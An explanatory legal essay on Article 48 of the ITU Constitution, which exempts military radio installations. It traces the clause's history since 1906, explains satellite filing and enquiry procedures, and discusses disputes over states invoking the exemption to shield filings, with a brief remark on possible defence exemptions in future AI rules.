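# The military exemption in Article 48 of the ITU Constitution and what it would mean for AI rules

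## How the ITU makes and applies radio rules

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Through it, governments agree which kinds of radio service may use which frequencies and orbits, so that one country's transmitters do not interfere with another's. Article 48 of the ITU Constitution leaves states "their entire freedom" over military radio installations, but states are still expected to meet certain duties for these installations so far as possible.

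The clause raises the question of how much freedom armed forces gain from it in practice when they use radio, and which duties still bind them. It also raises a question about artificial intelligence. The ITU has no binding rules on AI, though *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) reports that AI was among the subjects on which its members reached agreement in November 2026. If governments ever write binding AI rules there, a similar clause could exempt defence AI. Answering either question first requires knowing what the ITU demands of a station that has no exemption.

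### The treaties and whom they bind

The Constitution is the ITU's basic treaty, which sets the Union's purposes, creates its organs and lays down the general duties of members. The Convention adds working details, such as the functions of officials and the procedure for arbitration. The Administrative Regulations rank below both and consist of two sets. The Radio Regulations divide the spectrum among services and set the procedures for using it, while the International Telecommunication Regulations cover international telecommunications more generally. All four texts are binding treaties.

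If the ITU's treaties conflict, the Constitution prevails over the Convention, and the Convention over both sets of Regulations. The conference that revises the Radio Regulations must keep its decisions in line with the Constitution, so it cannot narrow Article 48. Narrowing it would require amending the Constitution. A member must propose the amendment at least eight months before a Plenipotentiary Conference, the ITU's supreme body, and two-thirds of the accredited delegations with a vote must approve it. The amendment then takes effect only among the states that ratify it.

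Article 6 of the Constitution requires each member state to follow the rules in every station it sets up or operates, if the station takes part in international services or could cause harmful interference abroad. The state must also impose the rules on the private operators it authorises, if their stations meet the same test. The only exception is for services that Article 48 exempts. A weak military radio that operates deep inside a large country and takes no part in international services would not meet the test, so Article 6 would not apply to it even if Article 48 did not exist.

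ITU members are not always bound by the same version of the Radio Regulations. A state that ratifies the Constitution and the Convention accepts the Regulations adopted by conferences up to the time of signing, but a later revision binds it only with its consent. A state that signs a revision applies it provisionally from the day it takes effect, unless it objected at signature. If it then says nothing for thirty-six months, the ITU treats it as having consented. The current edition, ITU's *Radio Regulations* (2024), incorporates the decisions of nine conferences held between 1995 and 2023, and most of its provisions took effect on 1 January 2025. According to the Dutch treaty record, Overheid.nl's *Partial revision of the Radio Regulations* (2023), the revision applied provisionally to the Netherlands from that day and fully entered into force on 29 January 2025.

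States can also make reservations. Under the Final Acts of the 2023 conference (in Tractatenblad's *Radioreglement 1979*, 2024), if a state reserves its position on a provision, other members need not observe that provision towards it.

### From a filing to a recorded frequency

A company that wants to run a communications satellite in geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above the same point on the equator, needs a licence from its own government. The ITU does not issue one, because licensing remains a sovereign matter. SatNews' *The Radio Regulations Treaty* (2026) gives the Federal Communications Commission in the United States and Ofcom in the United Kingdom as examples of licensing bodies. The government department responsible for the country's ITU obligations, which the treaties call its "administration", then deals with the ITU in Geneva.

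By this point governments have already agreed which services may use each band, which is called an allocation. The company needs a frequency assignment, which is narrower. Tractatenblad's *Radioreglement 1979*, an official Dutch printing of the 2019 text of the Regulations, defines an assignment as an administration's authorisation for a radio station to use a frequency under specified conditions. The company's government wants other countries to respect that assignment.

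In some bands, states have agreed in advance on a plan that divides up the frequencies. Elsewhere, a filing goes through coordination, notification and recording. The current English text of the rules for this process is in Overheid.nl's *Radioreglement 1979* (2023).

Coordination is a negotiation between administrations whose satellite networks might interfere with each other. The administration planning a new satellite sends its technical characteristics to the Radiocommunication Bureau, the ITU office that processes filings. If the complete request arrives on 1 March 2027, the Bureau has until 1 July to check it against the frequency table, identify the administrations whose networks might conflict with the new satellite, and publish the details. If the Bureau is late, it must explain the delay. The other administrations then have four months from publication to agree or object, and any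 that object must supply data on their own frequency assignments. Both sides must then make "every possible mutual effort" to find a solution. If they change the characteristics of their networks, they report the changes to the Bureau.

An administration cannot block a newcomer by ignoring its letter, because the newcomer can ask the Bureau to step in. The Bureau sends a request, waits thirty days, sends a reminder and waits fifteen more. If the state still hasn't replied, the rules treat it as having promised that it will not complain of harmful interference from the new satellite and that its own stations will not cause harmful interference to that satellite.

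The administration then notifies the Bureau of the assignment, no more than three years before the satellite starts work. The Bureau examines notices in the order they arrive, checking whether each assignment fits the frequency table and the other rules, and whether the administration has completed coordination. If coordination has failed, the Bureau assesses the probability of harmful interference. If the findings are favourable, it records the assignment in the Master International Frequency Register (Master Register).

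If the Bureau makes an unfavourable finding on interference, it returns the notice, but the administration may resubmit it and insist. The Bureau must then enter the assignment, noting the administrations whose assignments were the basis for the finding. If the new satellite actually causes harmful interference to those assignments, its administration must stop the interference at once. States can also use a frequency in breach of the table, provided, according to an ITU seminar paper, that the station causes no harmful interference to stations that follow the rules and claims no protection from them. The Master Register lists such an assignment for information only.

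An entry that the Bureau makes before launch is provisional. The satellite has to come into use within seven years of the date the Bureau received the coordination request, which is 1 March 2034 in this example. For a geostationary satellite, "use" means that a spacecraft able to transmit or receive on the frequency has stayed at the notified position for ninety days without a break, even if it has carried no traffic. The administration reports to the Bureau within thirty days of the end of the ninety days. If the seven years run out with no satellite in place, the Bureau warns the administration and cancels the filing.

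The Bureau can review an entry years after recording it. Under No. 13.6 of the Radio Regulations, when reliable information suggests that nobody is using an assignment, or that the station differs from the one on file, the Bureau asks the administration to clarify. The administration has three months to answer. If it doesn't, the Bureau sends two reminders, each allowing another month. If the administration still doesn't reply, or if it disputes the Bureau's conclusion, the Radio Regulations Board, a panel of elected experts, decides whether to cancel the entry. Until then, the Bureau continues to take the entry into account when it examines other states' filings.

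### Why states want an entry

A recorded assignment with a favourable finding has "the right to international recognition". According to an ITU seminar paper on the register, this means that other administrations must take the assignment into account when they make their own, to avoid harmful interference. If a station that breaks the frequency table interferes with the recorded one, it has to stop as soon as its administration hears of the problem. SATRC (2025), the council of South Asian telecommunications regulators, lists international recognition among the purposes of the Master Register, alongside fair access to the spectrum for all members.

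Good satellite positions are scarce. Jakhu argues in *Dispute Resolution under the ITU Agreements* that no meaningful space activity is possible without interference-free frequencies and geostationary positions, both of which states have to share. Operating a satellite before completing the procedure earns a government no priority, so it has strong reason to file early. It also has some reason to keep entries it no longer uses, because latecomers must still plan around them. The seven-year limit, the ninety-day test and the Bureau's enquiries work against such hoarding, but they depend heavily on what the filing state is willing to disclose.

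### What counts as harmful interference

Article 45 of the Constitution requires all stations, "whatever their purpose", to operate without causing harmful interference to other members' radio services that follow the Radio Regulations.

The Annex to the Constitution defines interference as harmful if it "endangers the functioning of a radionavigation service or of other safety services", or if it "seriously degrades, obstructs or repeatedly interrupts" any other radio service that is "operating in accordance with the Radio Regulations". Navigation and safety services get stricter protection because interference only has to endanger them to count as harmful. A brief crackle on a television link would not normally qualify, but a signal that makes an aircraft's navigation receiver unreliable would. Safety services include any radio service that people use, even temporarily, to safeguard life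 and property, so the stricter protection covers much more than distress channels.

When interference occurs, the affected station's administration contacts the administration responsible for the transmitter. They owe each other "the utmost goodwill and mutual assistance", and they undertake to act immediately on interference to distress and flight safety frequencies. If they can't resolve the problem, either can ask the Bureau to help trace the source and seek cooperation from the government concerned. The Bureau then sends the Board a report with draft recommendations.

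### Who decides, and with what force

The Bureau alone manages the Master Register. ITU (2025) also lists preventing harmful interference and carrying out conference decisions among the Bureau's tasks. Most filings go no further than the Bureau's engineers, who base their findings on the Regulations and the more detailed Rules of Procedure.

The Board approves those Rules, reviews Bureau decisions that an administration contests, rules on disputed cancellations and considers interference cases that the governments involved have failed to settle. It has twelve members or 6 per cent of the number of member states, whichever is greater. O'Grady (2026) counted 194 member states in *ITU meeting in Qatar to address digital opportunities and challenges*, so 6 per cent is just under twelve. The members serve part-time and in a personal capacity, as "custodians of an international public trust", and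 stay out of decisions that directly concern their own administrations. Their rulings are final for the Bureau and the Board, but an administration that asked for a review and lost can take the matter to a World Radiocommunication Conference.

That conference normally meets every three to four years and can revise the Radio Regulations. The next is due in 2027, and roughly 80 per cent of its agenda concerns space, according to Broadband Breakfast's *ITU Secretary-General* (2026). The Plenipotentiary Conference, which ranks above it, meets every four years to set general policy, elect the Board and the Bureau's director, and consider amendments to the Constitution. According to Gibson, 179 states took part in the latest one, in Doha in November 2026.

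The Constitution gives none of these bodies the power to fine a state or switch off a transmitter. A member loses its vote only if its arrears reach two years' contributions or it fails to ratify the treaties in time, so interfering with a neighbour's signals does not affect its vote. The Board can have a station's entry removed from the Master Register, which ends the entry's recognition, but the station can still transmit. States may settle a dispute over the treaties by negotiation or any other method they agree on, and failing that, a party can turn to arbitration. An optional protocol makes settlement compulsory, but only between the states that have joined it.

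The government with jurisdiction over a station is responsible for enforcing the rules against it. When its administration learns of an infringement, it must establish the facts and take the necessary action, which can mean revoking a commercial operator's licence. If the armed forces run the station, the government has to act against interference from its own transmitter.

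## What Article 48 says and where it came from

Article 48 governs how far that duty applies to military transmitters. It is headed "Installations for National Defence Services" and has three paragraphs, which the ITU numbers 202, 203 and 204. Military radio has several duties besides avoiding interference, and the interference duty is less firm than it sounds in the common summary, which is that military radio is exempt from all the ITU's rules except that duty.

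### The three paragraphs

No. 202 of the ITU Constitution is a single sentence: "Member States retain their entire freedom with regard to military radio installations." The word "retain" means that states had this freedom before they joined and did not give it up, so a navy does not need ITU's permission to exercise it. If Article 48 contained only this sentence, military stations would not even have a duty to avoid interference.

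Nevertheless, under No. 203, these installations "must, so far as possible, observe" rules on giving assistance in cases of distress and preventing harmful interference. The same requirement covers the Administrative Regulations on which frequencies to use and on types of emission, meaning the form of the signal, such as how it carries information.

The right frequency depends on "the nature of the service performed". Frequencies are allocated by kind of service, with little regard to who owns the transmitter. The 1947 rules, in the General Post Office's *International Radio Regulations* (1948), class a station by the service "in which it operates permanently or temporarily". An air force ground station that communicates with aircraft is therefore an aeronautical station and should use aeronautical frequencies if it can.

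The "statutory provisions" on distress and interference in the English text are most likely the ITU's own rules, not national statutes. The French text prevails when the language versions differ, and the French text of the 1932 Madrid convention has *dispositions réglementaires* at this point. The American translators rendered this as "regulatory provisions" in the U.S. Government's *Telecommunication Convention, General Radio Regulations, and Final Radio Protocol* (1932). If the phrase meant national statutes, a government could loosen its own duty by changing its own law.

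"So far as possible" qualifies every duty in No. 203. The Madrid text repeated the phrase before the rules on waves and frequencies, so those rules were no more binding than the rest. It is less clear how much the phrase requires. "Possible" is stricter than "convenient", and the verb in No. 203, "must", is stronger than the one in Article 44, under which states "shall endeavour" to limit the spectrum they use. An army that refuses to move a transmitter to a clear frequency, when it could do so without any military disadvantage, is in breach. But Article 48 names nobody to judge what was possible, and the armed forces usually hold most of the evidence, so another state would often struggle to prove the breach.

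No. 204 covers military stations that do civilian work, such as a naval coast station that relays calls from merchant ships. When military stations take part in "public correspondence", meaning traffic that a station must accept because it is at the public's disposal, they "must, in general, comply" with the rules for conducting that service. "In general" makes compliance the norm but allows exceptions, even when compliance is possible.

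The duty in No. 204 extends to "other services governed by the Administrative Regulations". The Radio Regulations govern nearly every use of radio, so a literal reading would apply No. 204 to almost any military transmitter and leave little of the freedom in No. 202. The older wording suggests a narrower meaning. The phrase in 1932 was "special services", and the General Post Office edition of the 1947 Regulations defines a special service as one that meets "specific needs of general utility". Its article on special services covers weather reports, time signals and notices to mariners. On that reading, No. 204 applies to a navy when it broadcasts the time to all shipping, but not when it communicates with its own ships.

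Article 48 does not expressly require a military station to go through coordination, notification or recording. A government can keep the station off the Master Register, and some governments have invoked the clause to stop the Bureau's enquiries into entries already there. But in ITU's *Summary of Decisions of the 90th Meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2022), the Board took the view that a military assignment has a right to recognition and protection only if it is in the register.

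### How the wording changed

Armed forces took part in radio diplomacy from the start. The delegate list in ITU's *Wireless Telegraph Conference* (1903) shows that Spain sent two army officers and a naval lieutenant to the preliminary conference in Berlin. The United States sent the general in charge of its military telegraph service.

The Berlin convention followed in 1906. It applied mainly to stations open to public service between the coast and ships at sea, according to the text in the U.S. Navy Department's *International Wireless Telegraph Convention* (1907). Governments kept "their entire liberty" over all other stations, "especially naval and military installations". However, Article 8 still required those stations, like commercial coast stations, to work "as far as possible" without disturbing others, and Article 9 required them to give absolute priority to distress calls from ships.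 Military stations that handled public messages also had to follow the rules on transmission and rates.

Article 7 of the convention also allowed a government to install extra equipment at a public station for special communications and keep the details secret.

The London convention of 1912 extended the freedom of naval and military installations to stations that communicate "between fixed points", in the wording of the official British text, His Majesty's Stationery Office's *International Radiotelegraph Convention* (1913). Articles 8 and 9 still applied to all of these stations. Before the conference, the Belgian Congo had asked for rules on fixed stations. The delegates agreed to very few, but they did prevent a fixed station from refusing another's messages because the two used different radio systems.

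Governments left little record of why they wanted the defence clause. The Government Printing Office's *International Radio Telegraph Convention of Berlin* (1912) lists the changes that governments proposed before the London conference, often with reasons, but it includes no proposed changes to Article 21, the clause on military stations. The only proposal about national defence came from Russia, which wanted to limit every state to one vote on military questions. Under the Berlin rules, a colonial power could have up to six votes. The lack of proposals on Article 21 suggests that the clause was uncontroversial by then, but it doesn't show what the drafters intended in 1906.

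The clause had roughly its present shape by the Madrid convention of 1932, which merged the telegraph and radiotelegraph unions into the ITU. The French text still gave states *entière liberté*, as it had since Berlin, although the U.S. Government translation has "full freedom" where earlier translations had "entire liberty". Military stations now had to follow the rules on types of waves and on frequencies "so far as possible". If they handled public messages, they also had to comply "in general" with the rules for the whole conduct of the service. Their distress duty was weaker than before because it, too, now applied only "so far as possible".

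Article 35 of the 1932 Madrid convention required all stations, including civilian ones, to avoid interference "so far as possible", "regardless of their purpose". In 1947, 72 countries signed a revised convention at Atlantic City, according to the United Nations. Its contents list, in ITU's scanned copy, includes an article headed "Harmful Interference", where the Madrid heading was "Interference". By the Nairobi convention of 1982, the general rule no longer included the words "so far as possible", but the defence clause three articles later still did, as ITU's *International Telecommunications Convention* shows.

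| Treaty | Stations left free | Interference duty of military stations | Interference duty of other stations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin 1906 | All those outside the convention's main scope, "especially" military ones | As far as possible | As far as possible |
| London 1912 | The same, with fixed stations named as well | As far as possible | As far as possible |
| Madrid 1932 | Those outside Article 9 of the convention, "particularly" military ones | So far as possible | So far as possible |
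| Nairobi 1982 | Military installations of the army, naval and air forces | So far as possible | No qualification |
| Constitution today | Military installations | So far as possible | No qualification |

Military stations thus gained their special position on interference because states tightened the rule for all other stations. Over the same period, the class of free stations shrank from a much larger group in 1906, of which the military was the leading example, to military stations alone by 1982.

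The Constitution adopted at Geneva in 1992 replaced the Nairobi convention in July 1994. The current No. 202 no longer has the words "of their army, naval and air forces". A marginal note shows that the Plenipotentiary Conference of 1998 amended the paragraph, so the words were dropped either then or in 1992. Nos. 203 and 204 have no such note and are almost identical to the Nairobi text.

### Articles 6 and 45

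Two other articles of the Constitution affect how much No. 203 requires, and they seem to conflict. Article 6 excludes services exempted under Article 48 from its duty to comply, while Article 45 prohibits all stations, "whatever their purpose", from causing harmful interference.

The wording of the exemption is against the broadest argument a government could make from Article 6, that its armed forces have no obligations to the ITU. Article 6 exempts services only "in accordance with the provisions of Article 48", and those provisions include Nos. 203 and 204. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpreters give words their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. They also try to avoid readings that leave part of a text with no effect. If military stations had no obligations, two of the three paragraphs in Article 48 would have no effect. The Board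 also concluded in 2022 that the clause is not "a complete and definitive derogation" from the Regulations.

A neighbouring state that suffers interference would first invoke Article 45. It could argue that "whatever their purpose" includes military purposes, and that a signal does the same damage whoever sends it. The history offers some support, because military stations once had the same interference duty as everyone else. But if Article 45 applied to them in full, the words "so far as possible" in No. 203 would have no effect on interference. Article 6 also exempts military services from "the provisions of this Constitution", which include Article 45. Lawyers generally let a specific rule prevail over a general one, and No. 203 is specific to military stations.

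The best reading is that military stations have a real duty with a limited excuse. Article 45 sets the standard, and No. 203 excuses a military station only as far as it cannot meet that standard. Article 45's phrase "whatever their purpose" still covers police, research and broadcasting stations, among others. The drafting history fits this reading, since states removed the qualifier from the general rule and kept it for the armed forces. That history is weaker evidence than the text, because the change could have been an oversight.

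Distress calls raise the same problem. Article 46 obliges radio stations to accept them with absolute priority and to reply, while No. 203 requires military stations to follow the distress rules so far as possible. A warship in port with a staffed radio room has no excuse for ignoring a call, but a submarine on patrol might have one if replying would give away its position.

Private contractors are a harder case. Article 6 makes an exception for defence in its sentence about stations that states set up or operate themselves, but not in its sentence on private operators. If a company runs a communications link for an army, its government cannot rely on Article 6 alone. It has to argue that the link is a "military radio installation" under No. 202, which does not mention who operates it. That argument is plausible, but the text does not settle it.

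### What counts as military

The Constitution defines "government telecommunications" but not "military". Government telecommunications are messages from certain people and bodies, including heads of state, ministers, diplomats, commanders-in-chief and the International Court of Justice. Article 41 gives these messages priority over other traffic on request, so far as practicable. The drafters therefore had a term for official communications, but they did not use it in Article 48. A station does not qualify for the exemption just because a government owns it, and a commercial network does not become a military installation when a commander-in-chief sends a message over it.

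A military station can be identified by the organisation it belongs to, and the Nairobi wording supported this approach by mentioning the army, naval and air forces. Without those words, a state can more easily include stations that belong to a space force, a joint command or a defence ministry's own communications agency.

The other way is to ask what the station does. The heading of Article 48 refers to "national defence services", which suggests that a station's purpose matters as well as whether the military runs it. The Board also looked at use in 2022, when it expressed concern about assignments "not used for military radio installations". On this approach, a radio stops being military when an army hands it over to a civilian forestry service.

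A sensible test combines the two, so that the station should serve national defence and the armed forces or the defence ministry should control that use. In practice, the state concerned makes the first judgement, because it decides whether to invoke the clause.

### A radar, a satellite and a police network

Suppose a frigate has one radar for detecting aircraft and another on the bridge for avoiding collisions. Both are military, so Article 48 does not require the navy to coordinate or record them, but the navy must still follow the frequency rules so far as possible. Under the 1947 definitions, both radars come under radiolocation, which means finding a position or direction by radio. Because the bridge radar's purpose is to warn of obstructions during navigation, it also counts as radionavigation and may belong in a different band.

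If the air-search radar disrupts the navigation equipment of merchant ships near a port, the frigate must do what it can to limit the interference. On a routine visit, it could reduce power, stop transmitting towards the harbour or switch the radar off. If the ship expects a missile attack, switching off would leave it unable to see the missile coming, and the navy has a much better claim that it cannot comply. The excuse covers only what the threat makes necessary, so if another available frequency would work as well without the interference, the frigate should use it. Deliberate jamming is harder to fit into No. 203 because interference is its aim.

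Suppose a defence ministry owns a satellite with thirty transponders, the units that receive signals and send them back to Earth. Twenty serve only the armed forces, eight carry a commercial broadcaster's programmes, and two carry both military and commercial traffic. For simplicity, each transponder has its own frequency assignment.

The twenty military transponders fall under Article 48. Sharing a satellite with them does not exempt the eight commercial transponders from the ordinary rules. If the whole satellite counts as one military installation, No. 204 probably requires the commercial service to comply with those rules "in general". If each assignment counts separately, the eight are not military, and the rules apply to them in full.

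The choice of reading matters more for the two mixed transponders. No. 204 implies that a military installation can carry public traffic and still be military, which favours the ministry. In 2022 the Board took a stricter view: states should be able to invoke Article 48 only for assignments they use "exclusively for military radio installations", not for those that military and non-military installations share. On that view, the ministry could not invoke Article 48 for the mixed transponders, because the broadcaster's ground stations are non-military.

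The Board's approach would prevent a state from using a small amount of military traffic to exempt a commercial business. It is harder to reconcile with No. 204, because a military station that serves the public usually communicates with non-military stations. If that contact takes the frequency outside Article 48, the ordinary rules apply in full and the words "in general" have little effect. The Board asked the 2022 Plenipotentiary Conference to confirm its reading, so it evidently did not think the text settled the matter.

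In most countries, Article 48 does not apply to a national police network, because police work is government work but not national defence. Under the Berlin convention, a police radio on land would have been exempt because it was not open to public service with ships. It lost that exemption when the clause was narrowed to military installations.

The police's obligations to the ITU today depend partly on geography. A weak transmitter far from any border may fall outside Article 6 altogether. Near a border, the police network must avoid harmful interference with foreign services, and the police cannot excuse interference by saying it was impossible to avoid. In return, the network gets the stricter protection given to safety services when the police use their radios to protect life and property.

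Some countries have police forces with military status, such as France's Gendarmerie and Italy's Carabinieri. If the exemption depends on which organisation operates a radio, all their radios might qualify. If it depends on the radio's function, one used for traffic patrols would not qualify, but one used alongside the army on a military operation would. The function test fits the heading of Article 48 better, and it stops a state from exempting ordinary policing by giving its officers military rank.

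## How states have used the clause to shield satellite filings

A state's own judgement that a station is military matters most when the Bureau suspects that a filing has no corresponding satellite. The Bureau asks the government whether a recorded assignment is in use, and the government replies that Article 48 applies. For several years before members changed the practice in 2022, that reply ended the enquiry.

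### What the Bureau asks for

According to ITU's *Report by the Radio Regulations Board to WRC-19 on Resolution 80 (Rev.WRC-07)* (2018), another government can request an enquiry under No. 13.6, the Board can order one, or the Bureau can open one on its own initiative. The Bureau usually does so after a government reports that it has started, suspended or resumed the use of an assignment. The Bureau began opening enquiries systematically in 2009. At first it checked only that a satellite was operating at the recorded position in the right frequency range. Since 2014 it has checked which exact bands the satellite carries.

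Governments that request an enquiry often have something to gain from it. If a newcomer cannot reach a coordination agreement with the owner of an older filing, it can try to have that filing cancelled. In ITU's *Report by the Radio Regulations Board to WRC-15 on Resolution 80 (Rev.WRC-07)* (2015), the Board said such requests were becoming more common as the geostationary orbit filled up. Some governments had sought cancellation instead of continuing to negotiate.

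A rival can support its request with launch companies' websites, licences, public satellite-tracking databases, press reports or its own monitoring data. The Board treats this material as enough to open an enquiry but not to settle one, because some facts about satellites are secret and some published ones are wrong. The government under enquiry normally has to provide the evidence that settles it. The Bureau asks that government to name the satellite and show that the satellite could transmit or receive on the recorded frequencies. If the answer does not show this, the Bureau and the Board treat it as no answer.

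No. 13.6 sets no limit on how far back an enquiry can go, though the Bureau normally looks back about three years when it acts on its own initiative. A working satellite does not make up for an earlier gap, as China found in a case recorded in ITU's *Minutes of the 81st Meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2019). In October 2017 China reported that a new satellite, ASIASAT 9, had started operating at 122° East. The Bureau then noticed that three older Chinese filings at the same position included bands that the previous satellite apparently had not carried, although the Master Register showed those bands in use since 1998.

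When the Bureau wrote to China that November, ASIASAT 9 was already using the bands. China had not invoked Article 48, but it had completed all the coordination, and no other government had complained. Several Board members objected to cancelling frequencies that a working satellite was using. The Board cancelled them anyway, because China had not shown that any satellite had used them before ASIASAT 9 arrived. It suspended the cancellation until the end of the 2019 World Radiocommunication Conference, which gave China time to appeal.

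The Bureau still brings such cases. ITU minutes from 2026 list a request to cancel the assignments of a network called KSU_CUBESAT.

### A filing with no satellite

A hypothetical case under the practice that followed the 2015 conference shows how much a state could gain by invoking Article 48. Suppose the Bureau receives State A's filing for a geostationary network on 1 March 2010, giving A until 1 March 2017 to bring it into use. Although A has launched nothing, it reports on 10 February 2017 that a satellite has been at the notified position since 1 November 2016. That is more than the required ninety days, and the Bureau records the assignments.

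State B filed in June 2013 to use the same frequencies from a position one degree away, and its deadline is 1 June 2020. Because A filed first, B has to seek A's agreement. A insists that B transmit at lower power over the region both want to serve. In May 2018, B sends the Bureau launch records and tracking data that show no satellite at A's position. The Bureau considers this evidence reliable and writes to A on 1 June.

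If A did not reply or sent no evidence after two reminders, the Bureau could, from 1 November, ask the Board to cancel the entry. If the Board did so, A would have to appeal to the next conference or file again, behind B in priority.

On 20 August 2018, however, A replies that the assignments come under Article 48. The Bureau can no longer ask which satellite is at the position, or whether there is one, so it closes the enquiry. A keeps its entry, the recognition that comes with it, and its priority over B. If A launches a satellite in 2022, five years late, it can claim protection as if the satellite had been there all along.

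B can still launch, notify its network without A's agreement and insist on an entry. It can't interfere with A's satellite while A's position is empty, but it would have to stop any harmful interference as soon as that satellite arrived. As its own deadline approaches, B must therefore choose between building a satellite that may lose its best frequencies within a few years and accepting A's terms, which means designing around a satellite that doesn't exist.

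In its report to the 2019 conference, the Board relied on the principle that an unlawful act cannot create legal rights. On that principle, A's false report gave it no right to the entry, and neither did invoking Article 48. Invoking the article still helped A in practice, because it stopped the Bureau and the Board from establishing that A's report was false.

### What the 2015 conference decided

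Before the 2015 World Radiocommunication Conference, a government could benefit from Article 48 without naming it. The Board's report to that conference described governments that told the Bureau they were using their assignments for "strategic governmental purposes". The Bureau took this as a reference to Article 48 and dropped the enquiry.

The Board asked the conference whether a government should have to invoke Article 48 explicitly. It also asked whether the clause should cover only stations that carry nothing but official messages, and whether it should exclude broadcasting stations, since they transmit to the general public.

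According to ITU's *WRC-15 decisions included in the minutes of plenary meetings* (2016), the conference decided that Article 48 refers to military radio installations, not to government stations in general, so the Bureau should not assume that a government is relying on it unless the government explicitly says so. But the conference refused to limit the clause to any class of station or kind of service. That refusal is defensible, because armed forces use many kinds of radio, including broadcasts to their own troops. It also meant that the Bureau could not reject an invocation just because the filing described a television satellite.

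In the account that ITU published in July 2022, the Board said the conference had concluded that neither the Bureau nor the Board could request information after a state explicitly invoked Article 48. The decision that the Bureau circulated to governments in January 2016 contains no such rule. It covers when the Bureau should not infer that a state has invoked the article, but not what should happen after a state does so explicitly.

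People at the ITU disagreed from the start about whether Article 48 exempts military installations from enquiries under No. 13.6. ITU's *Minutes of the 71st Meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2016) record that in February the Board member Khairov said the conference had given clear guidance that No. 13.6 did not apply to military installations. Henri, the head of the Bureau's space department, replied that it "did not establish an unequivocal link" between Article 48 and these enquiries.

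Henri's account is closer to the text, but the Board's reading is understandable. The conference knew from the Board's report that the Bureau dropped enquiries when governments relied on Article 48. It tightened the condition for doing so but did not object to the practice. The ban on further questions is therefore best understood as an old Bureau practice that the conference left in place and the Board came to treat as a rule.

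The Bureau also proposed to keep some flexibility for secret government satellites that were not military. It would close an enquiry if a government confirmed that the assignments were in use for governmental purposes and matched the filing. France, Luxembourg, the United Kingdom and Norway objected, and the Board agreed. From 28 November 2015, the day after the conference ended, a government had to invoke Article 48 explicitly or answer the Bureau's questions in full.

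Board member Ito had warned that under the Bureau's proposal a government could avoid proving that its satellite existed. The same objection applied to a government that cited Article 48, but the Board did not ask for a minimum of proof in those cases. Another member, Strelets, opposed any attempt to define military installations. He said that the Board lacked the expertise and that the notifying government should decide.

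### Italy, Greece and France

At the same meeting in February 2016, the Board reversed its cancellation of assignments in a 0.6 MHz-wide band of the Italian network SICRAL-4-21.8E because Italy had invoked Article 48. The Board had cancelled them in October 2015 because, as Board member Bessi recalled, Italy had not brought them into use. Members had noticed then that the information came from Italy's defence ministry and had asked whether Article 48 applied. They learned that Italy would have to cite it explicitly.

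Italy invoked Article 48 on 16 November 2015. The conference adopted its decision a week later, on 23 November (ITU, *Minutes of the Eighth Plenary Meeting*, 2015). The Board then told the Bureau to restore the assignments. Bessi said the Board had no choice, but he hoped other governments would not treat the case as a precedent.

Italy invoked Article 48 only after the Board had ruled against it, but that timing does not make it misuse. The defence ministry's involvement supports the claim that the network was military, and another member, Wilson, said it clearly was. But the Board had cancelled the assignments for lack of use, and the minutes mention no new evidence of use when it restored them.

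When Greece invoked Article 48, it protected only part of its filing. In March 2019 France asked the Board to remove the Greek network HELLAS-SAT-2G, at 39° East, from four bands, according to the title of ITU's *Submission by the Administration of France requesting the suppression of the frequency* (2019). De Selding's *Fearing interference with military broadband satellite, France asks ITU regulators to annul* reports that Greece and Saudi Arabia were about to use the frequencies for a military payload. A Franco-Italian military satellite was operating one degree away.

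De Selding reported in *ITU, facing intractable issues between France and Greece, Britain and Saudia Arabia* that the Board put off a decision on 22 March and asked both sides to keep talking. The Board also ordered an enquiry under No. 13.6. A week later, the Bureau wrote to Greece and noted that Greece had invoked Article 48 for two of the four bands, 20.2–21.2 GHz and 30–31 GHz. Those two bands made up 2 of the 6 GHz that France was challenging.

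Greece gave detailed information about its current operations but none about how it had first brought the frequencies into use in 2013, and argued that the Bureau should not reopen events that old. In July the Board's chair said she understood the enquiry to be closed for the two bands under Article 48, though she called the general situation over the clause unsatisfactory. Greece also wanted the enquiry into the other bands to end, but the Board was not ready to end it. Most of the members who spoke preferred to let the two governments look for a technical solution, since both satellites were already in orbit.

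France had benefited from the clause too. In 2015, when the Bureau asked about a French network at 38° East called ATHENA-FIDUS-38E, France replied that it used the network for national defence. It did not cite Article 48, but the Bureau treated the reply as an indirect invocation and closed the matter. A few months later, France was among the governments that insisted that states invoke the article explicitly.

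Board member Varlamov wanted to treat the two countries equally by asking France whether it was invoking Article 48. The chair doubted that the Board could ask this without applying the 2015 decision retroactively to a closed case. If de Selding's account of the payloads is right, both governments could plausibly claim the exemption, but neither had to prove when it had started using the frequencies it described as military.

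### Allegations and proof

By 2019, some governments had complained to the Board about two kinds of abuse. In one, a state invoked Article 48 after an enquiry had begun, to stop the enquiry and keep its entry. In the other, a state invoked it for frequencies it did not use for military purposes. The Board called both kinds of abuse "alleged" and took no position on the merits of individual complaints, but it was "very concerned" about the potential for misuse.

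In the Board's view, a state breaks the rules if it invokes Article 48 solely to prevent an enquiry. This standard is hard to apply because it depends on the state's motive, and timing alone is weak evidence of motive. A state with a real military satellite may have no reason to mention Article 48 until the Bureau asks about the satellite, which is also when a state trying to avoid an enquiry might invoke it.

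Non-military use is easier to detect. An operator may advertise its capacity to broadcasters, for example, or a government may describe the network as civilian. In one case, information a government had published itself seemed to show that its network was not military. The Board went no further than telling the Bureau to invite the government to explain, because it believed it had no mandate to decide cases under Article 48. The Board did not name the government or report its answer.

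A 2022 article on the website of the satellite technology company Kratos made stronger accusations. It said some countries had used the clause to hide that they had nothing in orbit, and others had used it to protect commercial broadcasts from interference complaints. The article named no country or network.

None of the named cases is proven misuse. That is only weak evidence that states have used the clause honestly, because invoking it stopped the process most likely to expose a false claim. The complaints are not strong evidence of misuse, because governments that complain often want the frequencies for themselves. The Board's repeated requests for guidance are stronger evidence, because its members had seen the correspondence in disputed cases and were worried enough to ask two conferences for help.

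### The case for secrecy

An honest answer to the Bureau may identify a military satellite, the frequency bands it carries and the date it started or stopped working. An adversary could use the bands to prepare jamming, and a gap in the dates might show when a country was without a communications link. The Board acknowledged the "legitimate sensitivity" of defence matters when it explained why the Bureau stopped asking questions.

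The Board's procedures strengthen this argument. For transparency, it considers only documents without restrictions on access. If a government submits confidential material, the Bureau returns it and invites an unrestricted version. A defence ministry therefore could not show its evidence to the Board's twelve members in private. The Board admitted in 2015 that this practice might keep reliable information from it.

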